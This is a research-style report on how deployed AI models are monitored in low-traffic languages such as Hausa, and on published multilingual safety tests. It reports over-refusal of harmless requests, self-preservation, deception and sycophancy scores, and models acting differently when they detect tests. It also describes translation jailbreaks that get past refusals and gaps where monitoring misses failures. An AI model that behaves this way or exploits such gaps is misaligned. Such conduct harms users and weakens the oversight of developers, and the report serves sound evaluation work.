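# Monitoring AI Systems in Low-Volume Languages and Small User Communities

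## How deployed models are monitored, and which languages and groups are small

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude test their models before release and keep checking them afterwards. This later checking, called deployment monitoring, uses real conversations, user reports or repeated tests to find out how a system behaves. Developers want this evidence because users make requests that no test author thought of, and because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 700 million in mid-2025. Staff could not read every conversation, so companies sample conversations, use other models to label them, and look at grouped results.

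The method suits languages with a great many conversations but is much less suited to long-tail languages and small user communities. Long-tail languages make up a small share of a system's traffic, however many people speak them. Small user communities are groups of users who share a dialect, culture, condition or need and who produce little of the traffic.

### One conversation in Hausa

Suppose a mother in Kano, in northern Nigeria, asks an AI assistant in Hausa how much fever syrup to give her two-year-old, and it gives the dose for a much older child. She does not complain to the company, so whether anyone there learns of the mistake depends on what happens to the record of the conversation.

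Sampling means examining a small part of the traffic, such as one conversation in every thousand, to estimate the whole. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, describe how OpenAI does this. They used at least about 200,000 real conversations per model to estimate how often recent models misbehave, checking for 19 kinds of problem, including self-harm and fabricated facts. A random sample of that size includes languages roughly in proportion to their traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 were in Hausa (an invented figure), the sample would contain about 20 Hausa conversations.

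Software then identifies the language. A model can label a conversation without this step, but any result broken down by language depends on it. If the software mistakes Hausa for another language, the mother's conversation ends up in that language's statistics.

The next step is labelling. A grader is a model instructed to label whether a conversation shows a given behaviour, and a safety classifier is a model that flags or blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well either one works. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, so a grader that catches 80 of 100 wrong doses has a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged, so a grader that passes 990 of 1,000 sound answers has a specificity of 99%. A false negative is a real failure that goes unflagged, such as the syrup dose if the grader passes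 the answer.

False negatives occur in practice. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), an account of the company's tool for studying Claude conversations, mentions that its safety systems sometimes missed prohibited content when users had asked for a translation. There are reasons to expect more false negatives in Hausa. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, think that models acting as judges are probably less reliable in languages with little data. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit of public datasets, found that the only multi-turn dialogue data for Hausa comes from a single synthetic pipeline. It also found no dataset that covers Ajami, the Arabic-derived script in which some people write the language, so a classifier whose developers relied on those datasets would not have been exposed to Ajami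 before deployment.

Analysts may never see the conversation, even after a grader has flagged it. To protect privacy, a company can have software group similar conversations into clusters and summarize each one, so that staff read summaries instead of chats. Anthropic's Clio works this way, and it withholds any cluster that falls below an aggregation threshold, which is a minimum number of users or conversations. A handful of Hausa questions about children's medicine may not reach that threshold, or they may be placed in a large, mostly English cluster on the same subject whose summary doesn't mention Hausa.

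So a failure can go unseen because nobody sampled it, because the grader did not recognise it, or because a later step removed it from what analysts see. It has to get past all of these, which means the chances multiply:

$$P(\text{seen}) = s \times r \times v$$

Here *s* is the chance that the sample includes the conversation, *r* is the chance that the grader then recognises the failure (its sensitivity), and *v* is the chance that the result survives grouping and reaches an analyst.

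In a hypothetical example, an assistant handles 10 million English conversations and 10,000 Hausa conversations a week, and 1% of the conversations in each language contain the same kind of mistake. The company samples one conversation in a thousand. The weekly English sample contains 100 mistakes, and a grader with 80% sensitivity flags 80 of them, enough for somebody to notice the pattern. The weekly Hausa sample contains an average of 0.1 mistakes. If the grader's sensitivity in Hausa is 40%, it flags a mistake about once every 25 weeks.

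Suppose the company now grades every Hausa conversation. All 100 mistakes reach the grader, which flags 40. If a cluster needs 50 conversations before analysts may look at it, they still see nothing. If the grader were as sensitive in Hausa as it is in English (80%), it would flag 80 and the cluster would appear. But at the old sampling rate, even this better grader would flag only about one Hausa mistake every three months.

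### Few speakers, little text, little traffic

People often call a language "small" without saying what they are measuring, though a language can be small by one measure and large by another. Hausa is large by number of speakers, with over 80 million across West Africa, according to *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026), a study of speech recognition in Hausa and Fongbe.

Hausa is nonetheless low-resource, meaning it has little digital text or labelled data for training and testing models. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that trains models on African languages, gathered about 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Hausa from web collections. It found 2.9 billion for Swahili and 5.3 billion for Afrikaans, which has far fewer speakers than Hausa. Hausa has less text partly because so much of its material is spoken. *From Speech to Text Corpora* notes that YouTube has thousands of news,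 education and music videos in languages where written text is scarce.

Danish, by contrast, has a lot of online text for its number of speakers. According to *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025), Danish has 6 million speakers and makes up 0.43% of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, while Swahili has 200 million speakers and makes up 0.008%. Danish therefore has about 1,800 times as much text per speaker in the archive. Peppin and colleagues observe that the resources available for a language reflect who has historically had technology, not how many people speak the language.

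No public count of Hausa conversations with a major assistant seems to exist, so the evidence is indirect. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 44,114 ChatGPT conversations from 243 people in Nigeria, where Hausa is one of the main languages. English accounted for 96.2% of the conversations in which people asked the model to carry out a task and 85.4% of those in which they shared feelings or reflections. The researchers grouped all other languages together because they did not trust their language detector with romanised and mixed-language text. Their participants did paid work online and mostly knew English well, so the Nigerian public may well write less English.

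The pattern extends beyond Nigeria. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Most other languages, even Arabic, appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, and African languages were "effectively missing from usage entirely". Daepp and Slaughter took up to 250 users from each country, which gives small countries more weight than they have in real traffic, so the absence is unlikely to result from too many Americans in the sample. However, models have improved in many languages since 2024.

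People who know another language better may write in English because models answer poorly in their own language. Daepp and Slaughter compared usage with scores on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam for models. Use of a language stayed low and flat until models scored about 65 in it, then rose with the score. African languages averaged 41.3. The comparison cannot show that bad answers drive people to English, but a country-level study is consistent with that explanation. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), from Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, covered 147 countries and economies and found slower adoption where low-resource languages prevail, after allowing for income, electricity and internet access. If the explanation is right, a model's weakness in Hausa reduces the Hausa traffic its developer could use to find that weakness.

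Whether a language has low traffic also depends on the service. On *compar:IA* (2026), a French government site where people compare chatbots, 89.14% of prompts up to February 2026 were in French and 8.55% were in English. Spanish has hundreds of millions of speakers, but it is a long-tail language on the site, with 0.64% of prompts. Danish had more prompts than German (1,240 compared with 1,067).

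Low traffic and scarce text weaken different steps of monitoring. A grader can probably grade Danish quite well, but it is difficult to get enough Danish conversations into the sample. A language with heavy traffic and little text would be easy to sample but graded poorly. Hausa seems to have both problems, despite its 80 million speakers.

Some groups cannot be identified by the language of their conversations. Hausa speakers who write to an assistant in English, for example, are included among the English conversations in any count by language. Broad topic categories can also hide what a group uses an assistant for. OpenAI's scheme of 24 topics puts a question about symptoms and one about religious practice under the same heading, "Practical Guidance". When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead had software form topics separately from each country's conversations, translation between Urdu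 and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, at 7.2%, and religious questions became visible in Nigeria and Pakistan.

### Language shares in real traffic

Researchers without access to a company's logs rely on public collections of chats, and the best known is *WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free access to ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations, and they released just over a million. English makes up 53% of the turns, a turn being one user message with the model's reply. OpenAI has since tried using the collection as a stand-in for its own traffic when auditing newer models.

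*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations from a site where people can try out 25 models. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of five assistants had shared publicly. *State of AI* (2026) provides the most recent figures from a company about its own service. It analyses traffic on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models.

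| Data | Source | Unit | English | Other languages named | All the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Zhao and colleagues | turns | 52.94% | Chinese 13.38%, Russian 11.61%, French 3.42%, Spanish 2.66%, German 1.30% | 14.69% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Zhao and colleagues | turns | 78.00% | Russian 2.77%, Chinese 2.46%, Spanish 2.38%, German 1.54%, French 1.52% | 11.34% |
| ShareChat | Yan and colleagues | conversations | 61.8% | Japanese 18.0% | 20.2%, each under 3% |
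| OpenRouter | *State of AI* | tokens | 82.87% | Simplified Chinese 4.95%, Russian 2.47%, Spanish 1.43%, Thai 1.03% | 7.25% |

None of these sources represents chatbot use worldwide. Ai2, the institute that hosts WildChat, warns that the dataset's users were mainly developers and people connected with the IT sector, and OpenRouter's customers tend to come from the same groups. The sources also count different units. A programmer who pastes in a long English file adds thousands of tokens but only one turn. Still, English ranks first in every row, while the order of the other languages varies by service. Russian, for example, is 12% of WildChat and under 3% of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

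The last column contains the long-tail languages, but it is less informative than it looks. Zhao and colleagues counted 68 languages in WildChat, including any that appeared in more than 100 user prompts, or about 0.004% of the turns. Studies that do more than count languages can cover fewer of them. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026), a study of how users and models adapt to each other's style, needed roughly 2,500 suitable WildChat conversations per language and software for analysing each language. It covered eight languages, and Turkish was the only one outside the large European languages and Chinese.

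WildChat's language counts cannot include Hausa, because Zhao and colleagues labelled the languages with Lingua, a program that does not detect it. Lingua's documentation, *An accurate natural language detection library*, lists 75 languages, including Icelandic, Welsh, Maori, Swahili and Yoruba, but not Hausa. Lingua picks the likeliest language from its own list, so it will normally label a Hausa prompt as another language. The number of Hausa conversations in WildChat therefore cannot be determined from the published labels. The number of languages counted in a collection also depends on the method. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* reports more than 150, using a different identifier, while Zhao and colleagues give 65 for the same data.

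The companies behind the big assistants could do better, since they hold the full logs, but they publish little about the smallest languages and groups. Anthropic measured how often each language occurs in Claude conversations, but it illustrated the result with the favourite topics of Spanish, Chinese and Japanese users and gave no table of shares. Sheahan and Carroll compare failure rates across kinds of misbehaviour and across models, but they give no rate for any single language. They also do not say how many of the 200,000 or more conversations per model were in Hausa, or in anything other than English. *State of AI* names five languages and combines the others. Daepp and Slaughter left out countries with fewer than 50 users to protect their privacy, which is a sound reason, but doing so excludes some of the smallest groups. Peppin and colleagues note that developers do not routinely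 list the languages a model supports. An outsider therefore often cannot tell whether the company meant to serve the mother in Kano in her own language.

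## Failures found when models are tested in low-volume languages

A developer with only 20 Hausa conversations in its sample can still look for failures by writing test prompts, giving them to the model in Hausa and in English, and comparing the answers. Researchers have found many failures this way, mostly by making harmful requests and counting how often models comply. These tests can't measure how often real users run into a failure, because the testers choose the prompts.

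In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 1% in English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models were about three times as likely to give harmful answers in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users were not trying to attack the model.

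### Harmful requests in translation

The widest recent test, Migone's *Global Security Blind Spots* (2026), put harmful prompts to ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It comes from Welo Data, which sells multilingual evaluation and so has a commercial interest in finding gaps. According to Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), the prompts came from five existing collections and covered 14 kinds of harm. Commercial software translated them, people checked some of the translations, and an automated grader marked more than 210,000 answers as safe or unsafe, or about 266 per model in each language.

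Migone took the prompts that a model had answered safely in English and measured how often the same model answered them unsafely in translation:

$$\text{bypass rate} = \frac{\text{prompts answered safely in English but unsafely in translation}}{\text{prompts answered safely in English}}$$

The average bypass rate ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst. This rate is the share of prompts answered safely in English that the model answers unsafely in another language, so it can be high even when the language makes no difference. For example, a model that answers unsafely at random 30% of the time in every language would answer 70 of 100 prompts safely in English, then answer 21 of those 70 unsafely in Swahili, for a bypass rate of 30%. Welo Data's figures for the plain difference between English and other languages are lower. The share of unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25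 percentage points in the worst-affected models, and by less than 6 points in models that were unsafe in every language.

Welo Data reports that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families (the latter includes Yoruba and Swahili) than in low-resource Indo-European languages. But Migone warns that broken translations may account for part of the differences between families. The ranking of the models also depends on how the bypass rate is calculated. Migone calculated it from the same answers in three ways that should estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank. The study is better evidence that translation often gets around refusals than of which model is safest.

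Other researchers have found similar gaps in open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), translated prompts made Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models fail 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals. The study also tested prompts rewritten to suit local culture, with mixed results. In the eight languages for which the study gives examples, rewriting raised the failure rate of one Apertus model in all eight and lowered the rates of three other models in most.

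*IndicSafe* (2026) gave each of ten models 6,000 prompts across 12 Indic languages. The prompts were based on South Asian culture rather than translated from a general English test. Overall, 18.7% of the answers were unsafe, 18.4% were refusals and 12.4% were ambiguous. The unsafe share varied widely between models, with 49.5% for Qwen and 20.7% for GPT-4o. These figures have no English baseline, so they don't show how much worse the models behave in Indic languages than in English.

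Governments have also run a joint test, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry group's brief on testing for weapons and hacking risks, summarises the exercise. Of the five kinds of harm tested, protection was weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The partners mainly wanted to develop a common method and compare automated graders with human ones, so they treated the results for the two models as only indicative.

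### One model, one language, two very different rates

Results for the same model in the same language can differ widely between studies. Several groups have tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in Yoruba. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) gave it 572 translated harmful prompts, translated the answers back into English and graded them with the WildGuard safety classifier. The model complied with 82.9% of the prompts.

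Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, got unsafe answers to only 7 of 75 Yoruba prompts, or 9.3%. Gaikwad used different prompts, translation software and a different classifier, any of which could have contributed to the lower rate. No Yoruba speaker checked the unsafe answers, so the true number could be higher or lower. Neither percentage should be treated as the model's definitive failure rate in Yoruba.

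Comparing languages within one study is safer than comparing across studies, because the method stays the same. Gaikwad's test also included English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers to the 75 English prompts, but 35 to the 375 prompts in the other five languages (9.3%). If all six languages had the same underlying rate, a gap this large would occur about once in 770 tries. Most of the failures came from prompts that supply background text with the request. Outside English, the model gave unsafe answers to 24 of these 125 prompts, compared with 11 of the 250 plain requests. The test ran on one laptop in about two hours, so a small group of speakers could repeat it in their own language.

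### Hausa and its neighbours

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the West African languages Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, the last of which has about two million speakers. Faruna wrote 14 harmful requests per language and paired them with English versions. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

Faruna also defines a measure of how much of the English refusal behaviour disappears in another language, called Refusal Centroid Drift (RCD):

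$$\text{RCD}(L) = 1 - \frac{R_L}{R_{EN}}$$

Here $R_L$ is the refusal rate in language *L* and $R_{EN}$ is the rate in English. By this formula, the refusal rate in Hausa is 1 − 40/90, or about 56%, lower than in English. The published value is 50%, which is 90% minus 40%, and the values for the other three languages also match this subtraction. The refusal rates are therefore the better numbers to use.

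With 14 requests per language, a single answer changes the refusal rate by about seven percentage points. If Gemini refused 5 of the 14 requests in Igala, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, would run from about 16% to 61%. If it refused 8 of 14 in Yoruba, the interval would run from about 33% to 79%. Faruna attributes the order of the four languages to how much text each has online, but with so few requests the order could be due to chance.

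The gap with English is too large to be due to chance, but the test's design probably exaggerates it. The English requests were blunt, while the African-language ones put the same intent into a story, a historical account or a conversation with a royal figure, so language and framing changed together. The grader was a program that looked for English phrases such as "I can't" and "apologize", and counted very short replies as refusals. If Gemini wrote a longer refusal in Hausa, the program would normally count it as compliance. Faruna documents four harmful answers, one in each language, so not all the failures are grading errors. Repeating the test with more requests, matched framing and Hausa-speaking graders would give a better estimate of the failure rate.

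Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, avoided the problem of grading answers by studying only what happens inside small open models when they process harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected Google Translate's first version of the questions, then rewrote them in more natural local forms.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, known as a hidden state. Oppong and colleagues averaged the hidden states for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a direction, which earlier research had linked to refusals. They then did the same in each African language and measured how far the new direction ran along the English one:

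$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{EN} \cdot r_L}{r_{EN} \cdot r_{EN}} \times 100\%$$

Here $r_{EN}$ and $r_L$ are the directions in English and in the other language. A value of 100% means that harmful prompts in the other language push the model as far along the English refusal direction as harmful prompts in English do. Zero means they do not push it along that direction at all, and a negative value means they push it the opposite way.

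For Hausa, the retained share was 1.0% in Qwen2.5, −0.6% in Mistral and −1.6% in Llama. It was lower still for questions in natural local Hausa, between −2.2% and −3.7%. Almost every other combination of model and language was also under 10%. Swahili in Llama was the exception at 27%, but Swahili in Mistral was −7%.

The result suggests that whatever triggers refusals in English is mostly inactive in these languages. It does not show that the models comply with 99% of harmful requests in Hausa, because they may refuse through some other internal pattern that this measure would miss. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* is consistent with this result despite its title, because it classes Yoruba as a language in which Llama and Qwen are not safety-aligned.

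### Deception in six languages

Besides checking whether a model refuses harmful requests, developers want to know whether it deceives users or pursues goals of its own. A single question rarely reveals this, so Petri, an open-source auditing tool, uses three models to run and score whole conversations. The auditor receives a short description of a situation, plays the user, and can invent software tools and their outputs to make the situation convincing. The target, the model under test, responds over many turns. The judge then reads the transcript and scores the target from 1 to 10 on a list of behaviours, with higher scores for worse conduct.

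*LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running Petri with translated instructions on one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Scheming means secretly pursuing unwanted goals while pretending to be well behaved. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as the auditor, and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the instructions and judged the results. The researchers averaged the scores for five behaviours: emotional manipulation, self-preservation, self-serving bias, deception of the user and encouragement of delusions. Chinese scored 2.06, English 2.08, Spanish 2.63, Arabic 2.64, Portuguese 2.65 and Vietnamese 3.16. The last four averaged 34.2% higher than Chinese and English, a difference of about 0.7 points on the ten-point scale.

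Results from six languages do not support the title's claim that scheming *scales* with language coverage. To show this, the researchers would need to know each language's share of the training text and find that scores rise as that share falls. Qwen's developer does not publish the shares. Truong and colleagues estimated from related technical reports that English and Chinese make up most of the text. They grouped the other four languages, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Vietnamese, as medium- to low-resource, though all four have far more text than Hausa.

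The statistical test is also weaker than it looks. Truong and colleagues report a 1.9% probability of a gap this large by chance, but they treated the five behaviour scores of each language as separate observations. If each language counts as one observation, no comparison of these two groups could give a probability below 6.7%. There are 15 ways to choose two languages out of six, so English and Chinese would have the two lowest scores by chance one time in 15.

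Much of the gap also comes from one behaviour, self-preservation, which scored 1.0 in English, Chinese and Arabic, 2.6 in Portuguese, 3.4 in Spanish and 4.4 in Vietnamese. All these scores are multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with averages over just five conversations. Without self-preservation, the overall gap falls from 34% to about 18%. The results are a reason to run Petri in more languages and on more models, but they provide little evidence about long-tail languages.

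### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it in 38 languages with six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. They gave each model 150 prompts on each of 33 topics in every language, or 1.1 million cases in total.

The models did not write any answers. Each prompt came with two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and the researchers calculated which reply the model found more likely. To score a reply, they took the probability that the model gave to each token and averaged the logarithms:

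$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_N}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the reply, $p_1$ is the probability of the first token given the prompt, $p_2$ is the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on. Averaging keeps a long reply from scoring lower just because it is long. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply scores higher.

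| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Languages nearly absent from instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The low-resource group includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, and the last column covers five languages, among them Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Every model did worse in those five languages than in the high-resource ones. Dangerous topics had no extra protection. For Qwen, the increase was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and 18.2 points on neutral ones.

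Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M did about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, so the gap is not inevitable. The developers of both models had paid special attention to particular groups of languages, which for Sarvam-M were Indian languages. Shah and colleagues think the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, explains much of the difference. It breaks words in poorly covered languages into many small pieces. Models such as Mistral and Qwen were more sycophantic in languages with more pieces per word. But these languages also have less training text, and the study cannot fully separate the two causes.

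The rates in the last column are also hard to interpret because a model that picked replies at random would choose the agreeing one 50% of the time. Three of the six models scored between 55% and 58%, so part of the increase may come from models not understanding the text rather than from a stronger tendency to please the user. Random choice can't explain all of the increase, since several models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But the models may have chosen the agreeing replies in those languages simply because the translated wording was more predictable. To find out, researchers would have to let the models write their own answers and have Khmer and Lao speakers read them.

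### Models that do worse in English

The studies so far mostly found that English was the safest language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found many cases of the opposite. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts that Deng and colleagues published in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 61 configurations, each a commercial model with particular settings for how randomly it chooses words. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, which gave 1.9 million responses.

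A failure rate alone does not show why a model failed. The model may be weak, the prompt may be difficult, the language may cause problems in general, or a particular prompt may cause problems in a particular language. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Their version has four main quantities.

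| Quantity | What it measures | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| θ, safety ability | How reliably a configuration gives safe answers | A weak model from a difficult test |
| β, prompt hardness | How hard a prompt is to answer safely in English | A difficult prompt from a weak model |
| γ, language difficulty | How much harder a language makes prompts in general | A language-wide problem from trouble with a few prompts |
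| τ, cross-lingual gap | How much harder one prompt is in one language, beyond β and γ | A bad translation or a culture-bound idea from a language-wide problem |

The probability of a safe answer from configuration *j* to prompt *i* in language *L* is:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The term α is larger for prompts that distinguish sharply between safe and unsafe models, and δ adjusts a configuration's ability in a particular language. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

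In an invented example, α is 1 and δ is 0. A configuration with an ability of 2 is given a prompt with a hardness of 0.5, so in English the difference is 1.5 and the chance of a safe answer is 82%. If Javanese adds a language difficulty of 0.5, the chance falls to 73%. If this prompt also has a cross-lingual gap of 1 in Javanese, the difference is zero and the chance is 50%. Most of the drop from 82% to 50% comes from the gap on this one prompt, but the total drop alone does not show that.

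The data alone cannot always separate γ from τ, because if every prompt is harder in Javanese, either could account for the difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and kept their τ close to zero, as a baseline for the others.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. The Grok and DeepSeek configurations cover only five models, each tested in four settings, so the reversal is less widespread than 22 out of 61 suggests. It also matters little in practice for DeepSeek, which failed only about 3% of the time overall. But the difference was large for Grok, which failed on 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected.

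Zhang and colleagues had another model look for answers that showed a failure to understand the question. These made up 2.2% of the total, too few to explain why Grok seemed safer in Bengali. They also read 300 pairs of answers from the configurations that did worst in English. The English answers complied in detail, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals. On XSafety, a separate collection of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, this time including eight GPT configurations. Zhang and colleagues do not know why some configurations do worst in English.

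Models still had problems in low-resource languages. After accounting for the general effect of each language, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models also more often gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt in low-resource languages, so a tester who asks each question once could easily miss a failure that appears on a later try.

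The method may also help with languages that nobody has tested. When Zhang and colleagues left one language out and predicted its results from the others, they ranked a randomly chosen safe answer above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Predictions based on average failure rates by language did no better than guessing.

### Bad translations, incoherent answers and missing skills

Differences between languages can also come from the test itself, most obviously from translation errors, since most of these studies translated English prompts. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check 945 of the MultiJail translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The speakers found noticeable problems in 11%, although Deng and colleagues had said that native translators produced the set. One translation turned a phrase about starting a car without its key into one about warming the car up.

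A translation error like this can make a model look worse than it is. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), for example, the grader compared each answer with the English original of the prompt, so it could mark harmless advice on warming up a car as help with stealing one. An error can also make a model look safer than it is, because the model may get credit for a safe answer when the translated prompt was no longer harmful.

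On average, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the cross-lingual gap. It mattered more in extreme cases, where Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the 50 prompts with the largest gaps. Even when the translation was perfect, native speakers who reviewed 30 prompts with extreme gaps found a cultural problem in 12, such as a reference to an American institution or a phrase that sounded less threatening in their language.

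Another error occurs when a model replies to a harmful request with nonsense. A grader that can choose only between safe and unsafe will probably mark the reply as safe. Cohere Labs Community's *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* tested Tiny Aya Global, an open multilingual model, with prompts that mix languages in one sentence, and added a third label, "confused". About 30% of the model's replies received that label. A test with only two labels would have rated the model 96% safe.

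*AfriGuard* (2026) found that answers in African languages were more often both unsafe and poorly written than answers in English, and warns that a poorly written answer can be mistaken for a refusal. This error makes models look safer in low-resource languages than they are, so the real gap with English may be larger than measured.

Some prompts test a model's language skill instead of its safety. Gaikwad's test originally included 25 requests for copyrighted text. Llama would reproduce English song lyrics on request but could not do the same in Yoruba, because it cannot write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Counting these requests would have made Llama look less likely to violate copyright in Yoruba, so Gaikwad removed them from the results. The same problem can affect other requests. A model that cannot write a usable answer in Yoruba is less dangerous for now, but the danger may appear when a later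 version is better at the language. Yong, Menghini and Bach concluded that GPT-4 could already produce harmful content in low-resource languages.

Testing only with harmful requests also fails to show whether a model refuses harmless ones more often in some languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in English and 11 other languages. One of the two models refused harmful requests about equally often in all 12 languages, but it refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

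### Results for newer commercial models

Translating a harmful request into a low-resource language works much less well as a jailbreak on recent commercial models than it did in 2023. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested the MultiJail prompts in English and four low-resource languages. English still had the lowest failure rate for every model, but rates were low in all five languages, and the differences between languages were not statistically significant for any single model. In the earlier study by Deng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83.49% of the Swahili prompts.

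*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models on 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got a perfect 1.00 in English and across all four languages. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English, although two DeepSeek models did slightly better. Because English makes up a quarter of the full set, these differences understate the effect of the other languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall, so it must have averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages.

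The tests differ in several ways that may explain why these results seem to conflict with Migone's bypass rates of 21.9% to 44.4%. Migone covered 78 languages besides English, far more than either of the others, and the failures were concentrated in certain language families. Migone's measure also counts unsafe answers unrelated to language and any errors from broken translations. The newest models may well have closed the gap in the languages that testers use most often, but a score over four languages cannot show whether they have closed it in Hausa or Igala.

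## How traffic-based samples limit what an audit can detect

A developer can carry out a behavioural audit of real traffic by searching a sample of conversations for unwanted behaviour and estimating how often it occurs. Such an audit can show how often Hausa speakers run into a failure, which translated test prompts cannot. OpenAI has described one such audit in enough detail for outsiders to calculate what it could find in a small language.

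### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate how an unreleased model will behave by giving it conversations that people had with an earlier one. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations, giving every eligible message the same chance. They keep the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
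2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix a grader's instructions for each kind, and count how often the grader flags it. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

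The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. GPT-5 graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, help with violent crime and making up the results of software tools.

Models rarely classify simulated conversations as tests, because the prompts come from real users. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post about the same research, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly 100% of conventional tests.

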